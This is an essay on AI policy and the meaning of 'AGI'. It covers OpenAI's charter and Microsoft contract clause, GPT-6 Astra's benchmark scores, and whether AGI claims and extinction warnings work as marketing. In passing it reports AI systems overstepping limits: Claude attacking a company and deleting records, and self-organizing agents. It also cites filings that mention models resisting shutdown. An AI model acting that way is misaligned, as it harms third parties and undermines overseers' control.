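Matt O'Shaughnessy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had warned before the Bletchley summit that the idea of superintelligence might distort policy. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), he argued that AI was better understood as the latest stage in a long growth in the use of data and mathematics, and that the problems it raised, such as privacy and fairness, were mostly familiar. He suggested that policymakers ask whether worries about superintelligence were taking resources from known problems, justifying measures with serious drawbacks, or excluding people from the debate.

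He based this partly on technical doubts that now look weaker. He wrote that people usually still played the central role in the most striking examples of autonomous AI, but that is hard to say of the 1,200 agents that organized themselves in July 2026. His questions about policy don't depend on those doubts, because a government can neglect discrimination while focusing on another danger, whether that danger is real or imaginary.

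On resources, he pointed to the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which he said covered only models more powerful than any then in use. This let companies avoid questions about the products they were already selling. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, regulates software used in hiring, credit and policing as well as the largest models, and its list of possible systemic risks includes both discrimination and models that copy themselves. The Commission's code of practice for the largest models later narrowed the focus somewhat by singling out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who follow the code must always assess these four and look for other systemic risks too.

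Britain and the United States moved attention away from bias, as O'Shaughnessy feared, but not because ministers had become more afraid of superintelligence. The American administration that made the change was hostile to such fears. Trump's speeches in September 2026 are hard to reconcile with Bareis and colleagues' claim that ties between his government and technology investors helped move existential risk to "the center of US policymaking". Those investors may have had great influence, but the policies that followed were about winning a race and defending computers.

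O'Shaughnessy's second worry was about costly measures, and his main examples were licenses for training advanced models and tighter limits on selling chips to China. The licenses never came, and the order of June 2026 states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. In Europe, as Constantin explains, the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Washington has still intervened, temporarily banning one of Anthropic's more advanced models.

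The chip restrictions support O'Shaughnessy's argument better. They began in 2022, before ChatGPT, so fear of superintelligence can't have been their original cause, but they continued to expand. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) notes that, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. If whoever wins the race to superintelligence wins everything, almost any sacrifice to keep China behind looks justified. O'Shaughnessy expected alarm about the technology to push decisions in this direction, and ambition can have the same effect.

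His warning about exclusion has held up best. He predicted that urgency about superintelligence would push AI into security forums, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little say. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organizations and individuals, including trade unions, complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalized the people most affected by AI. By 2026 the NSA's director was deciding which American models counted as "covered", and the head of national intelligence was leading the president's task force. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups, but consultation would not make them members.

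It's harder to say how much of this shift toward security came from the talk of extreme risks in 2023. That talk helped to create the safety institutes, and governments could easily redirect institutes built for the most extreme risks. But models that can break into well-protected browsers would have attracted intelligence agencies however their risks were described. The secrecy also has a practical justification, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass. But it prevents civil rights groups and rival laboratories from checking whether the threshold is right.

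## What have AI companies meant by AGI?

Governments have mostly written their AI rules without the term AGI, but companies still use it. OpenAI has used it in its mission, in its contracts with Microsoft and, in September 2026, in the launch of GPT-6 Astra. A contract worth billions of dollars needs a more precise definition than a mission does, because somebody has to decide when AGI has arrived. People can also check a claim that a particular product is AGI, but whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies depends on whose definition they use.

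### The mission

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI uses "AGI" to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Willison (2026) found in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the charter has not changed since at least March 2019.

The definition is about what a machine does, so nobody has to decide whether it is conscious or really thinks. But most of its terms are hard to measure:

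- "Highly autonomous" doesn't say how much supervision is allowed. An agent might work alone for a day and then need an hour of checking.
- "Outperform" could mean doing the work better, faster or more cheaply, and the humans could be average workers or the best ones.
- "Most" could refer to tasks, jobs, hours or wages.
- "Economically valuable work" may or may not include physical work, and what counts as valuable changes as AI improves. If AI made translation almost free, translation would become a smaller part of the economy, and a measure based on current prices would give AI less credit for having taken it over.

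Whether a system outperforms humans at most work can depend on whether work is measured by pay or by number of workers. An economy might have four programmers who earn $150,000 each and six care workers who earn $50,000 each. A system that outperformed only the programmers would outperform humans at two-thirds of the work measured by pay, but only 40 percent measured by number of workers.

This matters because OpenAI also promises in the charter to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI suggests, as a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A company that didn't want to stop competing could probably interpret "AGI" in a way that meant its rival wasn't close.

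OpenAI has also defined AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, a definition Constantin cites in her report on the Astra launch. A system could meet this definition but not the first, because it would not be highly autonomous if somebody had to approve every step.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has complained about the term for years. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes him in January 2025 calling AGI "a very sloppy term". He preferred the company's five levels, which run from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an organization, and said that each of the five would count as AGI to some people. That summer he called AGI "not a super-useful term", according to Fortune (2025). He later said on a podcast that "we never defined that", Windows Central reported, although OpenAI's charter does define it. He also kept making predictions about AGI. In July 2026 he said it was very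 close and that GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's newest model, was near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. These remarks aren't necessarily inconsistent, since a person can dislike a word and still answer interviewers who use it, but they make it hard to know what he was predicting.

Google DeepMind's researchers treat AGI as a scale. Under the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, AI earns higher ratings as it improves, so AGI has no single arrival date. They rate autonomy separately, so a system could count as expert-level AGI even if people supervised everything it did. OpenAI's charter would not count such a system as AGI. In 2026 the company followed these levels with its list of ten cognitive faculties. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese commentary on the Astra launch, adds that DeepMind and the data science site Kaggle offered $200,000 in prizes for tests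 of five faculties that existing benchmarks measure badly.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic mostly avoids the term AGI because he thinks it has too many meanings. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote instead about "powerful AI", meaning a system that matches or beats top experts in most important fields and can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its owners could also run millions of copies at once, each working much faster than a person. This standard is higher than most definitions of AGI and fairly close to Bostrom's superintelligence, though the name sounds more modest. Unlike the charter, Amodei's definition includes the number of copies and their speed, which matter for risk because many fast copies could do far more good or harm than one.

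### Superintelligence as a brand

In 2025, some companies began to speak of superintelligence instead of AGI. Meta reorganized its AI work under the name Meta Superintelligence Labs in June, and a month later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence", an assistant that would know its users well and help them with their own goals. In November, Microsoft formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. He said he wanted "humanist superintelligence", which would serve people, stay within limits and tend to concentrate on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis.

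Bostrom's superintelligence had to be better than people in practically every field, and neither company used the word quite that way. A system that diagnoses diseases better than any doctor would be superhuman but narrow, like AlphaFold on the DeepMind grid. Zuckerberg's phrase describes who will use the machine more than how capable it will be. Altman has suggested a definition much closer to Bostrom's, a system that could run a country, a large company or a big scientific laboratory better than any person could, even a person helped by AI. That standard is demanding, though nobody is likely to test it by having a system run a country.

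Some tech leaders then began using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* describes a CNBC report that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had begun saying it instead of "AI" on their companies' earnings calls for the third quarter of 2026. President Trump had announced the same change for government documents in September, so they may have been following him. Investors on these calls can no longer tell from the word alone whether an executive means a product already on sale or a machine that doesn't exist yet.

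### The contract

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would "license some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover AGI, and OpenAI later said that its nonprofit's board would decide when the company had reached it.

The best argument for this clause is that it protected OpenAI's mission. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers, but it had promised that AGI would benefit everyone, so it kept AGI out of the deal. But the clause also let OpenAI decide whether it had reached AGI, and OpenAI would gain from saying so, because it would keep its most valuable technology to itself, while Microsoft would lose. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers was one reason not to declare AGI early.

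The charter's definition was far too loose for this purpose. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies set a financial test for AGI. According to the passage that Willison reproduces, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The test's existence is plausible because the report relied on documents that OpenAI had given investors, but the companies had not published the agreement, so outsiders can't check the exact wording.

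A profit test is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it measures earnings rather than capability. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024 alone, largely from advertising, and nobody called its search engine AGI. A machine that could do every human job would fail the test if it cost more to run than it earned. The test makes more sense as protection for investors. It favored Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money and could not plausibly have declared AGI for years. Still, the reported wording required only the *ability* to generate the profits, so OpenAI might have argued that it had reached AGI before investors received the money. That claim could have led to a long legal dispute.

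In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until the panel did so, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

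OpenAI therefore still stood to gain from a declaration of AGI, but its own declaration was no longer enough. Microsoft had less to lose than before, because the new terms let it use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even after AGI. It also owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, so it would share in whatever OpenAI gained. The announcement didn't name the experts or give the definition they would apply.

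On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. The statement didn't give the definition, so the public still couldn't tell whether the $100 billion test applied.

Two months later the companies dropped the clause. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

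The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in effect, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported this reading in September, when he told reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. In effect, each company got in April what it had wanted from the clause. OpenAI escaped exclusivity without having to prove that it had built AGI, and Microsoft no longer had to worry that a declaration would stop the payments. After that, neither company stood to gain or lose anything under the contract by saying that AGI had arrived.

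### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

Shortly before the Astra launch, according to 吴, Altman called AGI an extremely vague term and came close to calling it an irrelevant marketing term. 吴 doesn't specify where he said this, so the wording is less certain than in Altman's earlier complaints, which were similar.

On 3 September 2026, Brockman ended a press briefing on Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era." He had been more careful earlier. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from The New Stack in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He said he personally thought "we're there" and that readers could decide for themselves.

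Journalists reported this differently. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, and quoted the charter's definition beside the claim. Horne's version seems closer to what Brockman said, but Brockman was speaking as the company's president at its own launch, so it is hard to treat his statement as purely personal.

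吴 points out that "Astra is AGI" is a technical conclusion, while "we are in the AGI era" is a judgment about history. Someone who makes the technical claim should be able to name a definition of AGI and the evidence that Astra meets it. The historical claim is too vague for any test to refute. Brockman made the historical claim and, as his own opinion, something close to the technical one.

"Mission concept" is also an odd way to avoid the question, because OpenAI's mission contains its definition of AGI. The end of the Microsoft contract removed the financial consequences of declaring AGI but didn't change the charter. If Astra is a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, the event OpenAI was founded to prepare for has happened. Six months earlier, an expert panel would have had to rule on a formal declaration, but in September 2026 nobody had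 to.

Other people had already announced AGI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, had said in March that he thought people had already achieved it, and three days after the launch he posted that it had arrived. In 2024 he had expected AGI within five years if it meant passing almost every exam people have designed.

### Does Astra meet the definitions?

Astra's published scores are detailed enough to compare with three definitions of AGI: the one in OpenAI's charter, the one the ARC Prize Foundation uses, and Google DeepMind's levels.

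The charter is about work, so the most relevant scores come from tests that resemble jobs. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs, Astra completed 72.6 percent of tasks, taking about 40 minutes per task. It scored 74.1 percent on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks. It scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as closer to real office procedures.

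These scores don't show that Astra meets the charter's definition. A system that fails more than half the tasks in an office test doesn't look highly autonomous. But the scores don't strictly show that it falls short either, because "outperform" requires a comparison with people, and they give only the share of tasks Astra completed. An office worker might also fail many of them. OpenAI's own test, GDPval, does compare models' work with that of professionals in many occupations, but the company reported no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). That omission is strange, since OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. If physical jobs count, Astra can't do most of them.

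The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests that grew out of François Chollet's work, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into abstract games without telling it the rules or the goal. The system has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9 percent.

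ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that figure and reports another score of 62.7 percent. The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can use and remember. In the foundation's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness is a "provider adapter" for OpenAI's system. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories so that the model can continue from earlier work. The table shows the scores and the cost of each run, to the nearest thousand dollars.

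| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

More reasoning helped Astra a great deal in the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) adds that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. On the games it solved with both setups, Astra used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

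There is a good case for counting the higher score. A person playing these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and a test that erased everything except their notes would underestimate them. Customers also use models with software around them. The lower score is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same minimal interface. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, eight times Sol's score. The change of harness explains the remaining 37 points, but the model had improved enormously without it, so Constantin's title goes too far.

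The harness mattered for other systems too. In August, Nvidia said its system for running agents had scored 100 percent on the public version of the test, Franzen reports. In December, an updated model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also reached 100 percent, but only with the adapter, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

Even 99.9 percent doesn't meet the foundation's own definition of AGI, and 吴 quotes its team as saying that they don't claim Astra is AGI. The definition covers any skill a human can learn, while the test covers exploring and planning in abstract games. The foundation designs its tests to find what people can still do and AI can't, so a near-perfect score means that this test no longer finds a gap, though there may be others. Astra did very well by one measure of efficiency, usually needing fewer moves than the median human tester, but a person doesn't need thousands of dollars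 of computing to play some unfamiliar games. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, where answers are harder to check. The gap between Astra's scores in mathematics and in office work fits his prediction.

DeepMind's levels are the easiest of the three to meet. Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it doesn't need a body or autonomy. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level problems that most mathematicians couldn't solve. It scored 96 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates, recruited by OpenAI in 2024, scored about 70 percent. Astra is far above the median on tasks like these. There are no human scores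 to compare with its weaker results in office and professional work, and Morris and colleagues never listed the tasks that count, so nobody can officially give it the rating. It's still reasonable to think Astra is at least close to Competent AGI. DeepMind's definition therefore supports Brockman's opinion better than his own company's charter does.

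## Are AGI claims and extinction warnings a form of marketing?

Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era while launching a product. Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about AGI because it helps them sell, and some suspect the same of warnings that AI could kill everyone. The two accusations need separate evidence because promising AGI is an extreme form of ordinary salesmanship, whereas telling people that your technology might cause their extinction would ruin most businesses, so critics have to explain how it could help. There is fairly good evidence that companies use the promise of AGI to raise money and excuse harm. The evidence that extinction warnings bring in money is weak, and the way Anthropic described the danger to investors in October 2026 counts somewhat against that claim.

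### What a promise of AGI can buy

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who had dismissed talk of extinction as hype in 2023, turned to AGI itself two years later. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call it a vague term that helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect billions in private and public money. Laid out in steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. Nobody has defined AGI precisely, so a company can promise it without saying how anyone could check.
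2. The promised benefits are so large that they seem to justify almost any spending and excuse almost any harm.
3. Investors and governments act on the promise.
4. Companies therefore get money and leniency that they couldn't have got by describing the products they have.

Their examples are mostly public statements. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, stood beside President Trump at the announcement of Stargate, a huge data center project, and said AGI was coming "very, very soon". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. Schmidt's remark is the clearest case of an excuse, since it uses a machine that didn't exist to justify pollution that did. Hanna and Bender also think promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which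 the House of Representatives had just passed. (The Senate later removed it.)

These examples show that powerful people use AGI to sell things, but AI companies also had popular products by 2025, so it's unclear from the examples how much of the money depended on talk of AGI. Some of the examples aren't about AGI, such as the California governor's suggestion that AI could help with traffic and homelessness, which a politician might say about any new software.

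In the *Noema* magazine essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, explains how the promise of AGI could sustain itself. He points out that forecasters have often put AGI five to twenty years away, which is close enough to justify investing immediately but still delays accountability. Investors then fund AGI because it seems near, researchers join the companies because the money is there, and governments avoid regulating their national champions. He calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". Private owners keep the profits if the breakthroughs come, while the public bears much of the cost if they don't.

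The loop O'Sullivan describes is plausible, but it doesn't imply that anyone is being fooled. If money and talent do bring AGI closer, the investors were right. The predicted date hasn't kept receding either, since the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia were saying in 2026 that AGI was very close or had arrived. O'Sullivan also argues that talk of humanity's last invention justifies enormous valuations for companies with no consistent path to supporting themselves. This was a better explanation when the companies earned little. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so an investor can now have confidence in the company without believing in AGI.

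### Is AGI a bad goal for research?

The promise may also affect what scientists work on. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that researchers should stop using AGI as the single distant aim that guides their field. The 16 authors include Margaret Mitchell and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, both of whom had commented on the pause letter in 2023. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

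- Illusion of consensus: researchers use the same word and wrongly assume that they want the same thing.
- Supercharging bad science: the goal is so vague that no experiment could show that a claim about it is wrong.
- Presuming value-neutrality: people treat a political choice, such as which abilities count as intelligence, as a technical one.
- Goal lottery: money, luck or fashion decides which goal wins.
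- Generality debt: developers say their tool can do anything and put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalized exclusion: experts in other fields and the people AI affects get little say.

Generality debt is partly an engineering problem. Engineers usually test a machine under the conditions in which people will use it, but a system advertised for every environment has no normal conditions to test. The goal lottery is the trap closest to marketing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work without showing that economic value should be the measure of progress. They also worry that researchers chase top scores on popular tests for the attention and money they bring, including on tests that François Chollet designed to encourage new approaches. This argument would lead you to expect headlines like those about Astra's 99.9 percent on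 a successor to Chollet's test.

They recommend that researchers name specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more people help choose. They accept that the levels of AGI proposed by Morris and colleagues avoid some of the traps, but they don't think a better definition would be enough. They think much of AGI's appeal is that it gives the whole field one big goal, which conflicts with pursuing many. They also think the word has cultural associations that no definition can remove. People can attach a paradise or a catastrophe to it "in ways that support their calls for more power and resources".

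This is a good argument for asking anyone who mentions AGI to be more specific. It is a weaker argument that the goal has damaged research, because most of the evidence concerns problems found throughout AI research. A direct test would check whether results from projects that aim at AGI are harder to reproduce than results from similar projects that don't. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also say little about what the pursuit of generality has achieved. A general goal can produce specific results. For example, Astra, a general model, can solve research-level mathematics problems and find previously unknown flaws in web browsers.

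### How a warning might sell

An extinction warning could help a company in two ways. It could impress customers and investors, and it could give the company influence over the rules. The argument needs these premises:

1. A company that says its technology could destroy humanity implies that the technology is extraordinarily powerful.
2. Customers and investors will pay more for technology they believe is that powerful.
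3. The warning also makes the company look like one of the few organizations able to manage the danger, so governments listen to it.
4. The company uses that influence to get rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, or that apply to future machines and not to its current products.

O'Sullivan thinks AI executives present themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", who must build the dangerous machine before someone less responsible does. He argues that their safety teams give them moral cover, because ordinary regulation looks trivial beside research on preventing extinction. *Humanity in the Age of AI* goes further, claiming that dominant companies gain immunity from antitrust and privacy rules by posing as the only credible guardians of safety. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, adds that research institutes close to the industry help spread such speculation and that eager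 journalists sensationalize it.

AI executives also accuse one another of using fear as marketing. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman made the accusation on a podcast after Anthropic announced that Mythos could get past sophisticated computer defenses. Altman is a competitor, and he had signed the 2023 extinction statement himself. Outsiders could also check the claim about Mythos, and Epoch AI's index showed that the model was unusually good. Still, Altman had a point about this kind of warning. A company that warns about its model's hacking skills is also advertising them to customers such as banks, which could use the model to find flaws in their own systems.

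Warnings about loss of control are much harder to explain this way. A bank may want an agent that is good at hacking, but it doesn't want one that ignores its instructions. When Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked a real company and deleted records, the disclosure implied that the model was powerful but also that customers couldn't fully trust it. The premise about customers therefore holds for warnings about dangerous skills but fails, or at least needs a lot more support, for warnings about machines that escape control.

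Critics also disagree about what rules the companies want. Hanna and Bender describe AGI as a way to escape regulation, and O'Sullivan says the guardian's role requires "minimal regulation". Those who allege regulatory capture usually mean that companies welcome rules that keep out competitors. A company could want both, for example through a weak national law that cancels stricter state ones, but the critics would have to identify the law. California's SB 53 doesn't fit the charge of regulatory capture well, because its main publishing duties fall on the largest developers and spare their smaller rivals. Licenses for training advanced models would fit much better, but the United States never adopted them.

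O'Sullivan's proposals include requiring developers to demonstrate safety before they release a system and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. Many people who fear extinction want the same things. He objects mainly to letting the companies decide.

### Replies to the charge

Good and Bostrom both wrote about superintelligent machines long before OpenAI was founded in 2015. AI companies therefore didn't invent the warning about superintelligence, but they could still have adopted it because it was useful to them. O'Sullivan traces this history back to the 1950s and grants that the early theorists clarified real questions about control. But he objects that businesses and politicians distorted the theorists' ideas, and that rich donors helped those ideas spread further than expert agreement justified.

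Many people who give the warnings have little to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10 to 20 percent, Fortune (2026) reports. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". People who resign can still gain something, because they may keep shares in their old employer or attract attention, as Sharma did when his message reached about a million views. But giving up a well-paid job is an unlikely way to promote the company's product. These cases defeat the general claim that extinction warnings are advertising, though they don't show whether the executives who stayed are sincere.

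Swoboda and colleagues attribute the investment boom to ChatGPT rather than to talk of extinction, and they doubt that such talk would work as marketing. Warnings about a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon don't portray an all-powerful machine, so it isn't obvious why they would excite investors. Alarming people is also risky for a company, because worried voters and officials may demand more regulation of the products it sells now. Perhaps for this reason, not all companies do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, dismissed speculative predictions about AI and wanted people to focus on current problems.

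Swoboda and colleagues also mention a 2024 complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. If OpenAI believed that frightening stories were good for business, it had less reason to keep its staff quiet. But the complaint is only an allegation, and a company might welcome alarm when its chief executive controls the message while still wanting to stop engineers from raising it themselves.

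Warnings about AI can also put executives in danger by making the public afraid. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, and that the authorities found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would make humanity extinct. Harm to a speaker is evidence of sincerity only if the speaker expected it and spoke anyway. Altman probably didn't expect the attack, so it is weak evidence that he was sincere in 2023.

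### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has had to describe the dangers of AI to potential investors. On 26 October 2026 it published its S-1, the document a company must file with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. More than 90 of the roughly 300 pages describe risks, including ordinary ones such as debt and competition, but also models that resist being shut down and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

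A filing like this is meant to sell shares, but American law also requires it to describe the risks that would matter to a reasonable investor. If it leaves out or misstates something important, shareholders who lose money can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argued in September that extinction had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" because it set the company apart from its competitors. Discussing extinction in a filing signed by its officers and directors would carry more legal risk.

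Lawyers tend to list every possible risk in a company's filing because the law penalizes hiding a risk far more than listing too many. A long risk section is therefore weaker evidence of unusual danger than it seems. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the filing of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, has 50,400, though few people expect quantum computers to cause human extinction.

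Anthropic could hardly have left extinction out of the risk factors in its S-1 filing. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. In September the company's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, had publicly agreed with a colleague who resigned over the danger. Hubinger put the risk above 10 percent within the decade and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Omitting the subject after these statements would have invited lawsuits, so the warning would probably be in the filing whether or not the executives believed it.

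Investors may not mind the warning much either. A simple calculation helps with what Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) calls the unique challenge of weighing the technology's promise against its peril. Suppose a share would be worth $100 if humanity survived, and an investor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it won't. The share is then worth about $90, but every other company's shares also lose 10 percent of their value, because nobody would be alive to spend the money. The risk of extinction is therefore no reason to buy another company's shares instead.

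A catastrophe smaller than extinction could bankrupt Anthropic while its investors and competitors survived. Anthropic warned that no insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This warning got fewer headlines than the one about extinction, but it should worry shareholders more.

### Did the filing play the danger down?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long worried about extinction, thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as normal as possible. He complains that its SEC filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as routine. The main sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes at length, supports him. It begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Anthropic reports that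 some people are concerned without saying that it agrees with them. The sentence also limits the danger to systems that lack appropriate safeguards and gives no probability. Hubinger had been much blunter: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

The introduction is more confident, with Anthropic describing cures for major diseases and an economic transformation greater than those brought by industrialization, electricity, semiconductors and the internet. If extinction warnings attracted investors, you would expect a company to put them at the front and make them vivid. Anthropic put the benefits there and left extinction to the section that lawyers write. This is some evidence that its executives expected the warning to put investors off, or at least not to excite them, and that the company speaks differently to different audiences.

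Mowshowitz expects a catastrophe, so the filing's cautious legal language will always look too mild to him. Mills, by contrast, calls it "an unusually candid warning". They are comparing it with different things, since it is extremely frank for a stock-market filing but tame beside what Anthropic's own researchers say.

In his reading of the filing, Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it can't. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on the same process, so Anthropic is offering investors, as a source of profit, something that people who fear superintelligence consider especially dangerous. The company also admits that models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

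In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company said that its views had already attracted criticism from "influential political figures" and that it expected to keep speaking out. In September, President Trump had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel".

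Not all of these problems come from warning about extinction. Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute is better evidence that Anthropic will give up business for a principle than that it sincerely fears extinction. Its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw antitrust scrutiny whatever Amodei said about superintelligence. But the filing does count against the claim that safety warnings protect companies from antitrust rules. The damage has been bearable so far, since PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes the share sale as possibly the largest in history.

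### Telling a sincere warning from a useful one

Newport offers another explanation in an essay about Anthropic. He guesses that leaders such as Altman and Amodei see themselves as prophets of a machine that will either heal the world or destroy it. On this view, they believe what they say but are wrong. So only evidence about AI can show whether a company's warning is true, however sincere or cynical the company is.

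To judge sincerity, it helps to look for situations where a company would act differently if it believed its warning than if it merely found the warning useful.

| What to look at | A company that believes the warning | A company that only finds it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages and forecasts | They match its public statements | They treat the danger as remote |
| Lobbying | It supports rules that would slow it down | It supports rules that mainly burden rivals |
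| Safety promises that become expensive | It keeps them, or openly explains why it won't | It quietly weakens them |
| Evidence that a danger is smaller than feared | It tones the warning down | It repeats the warning |

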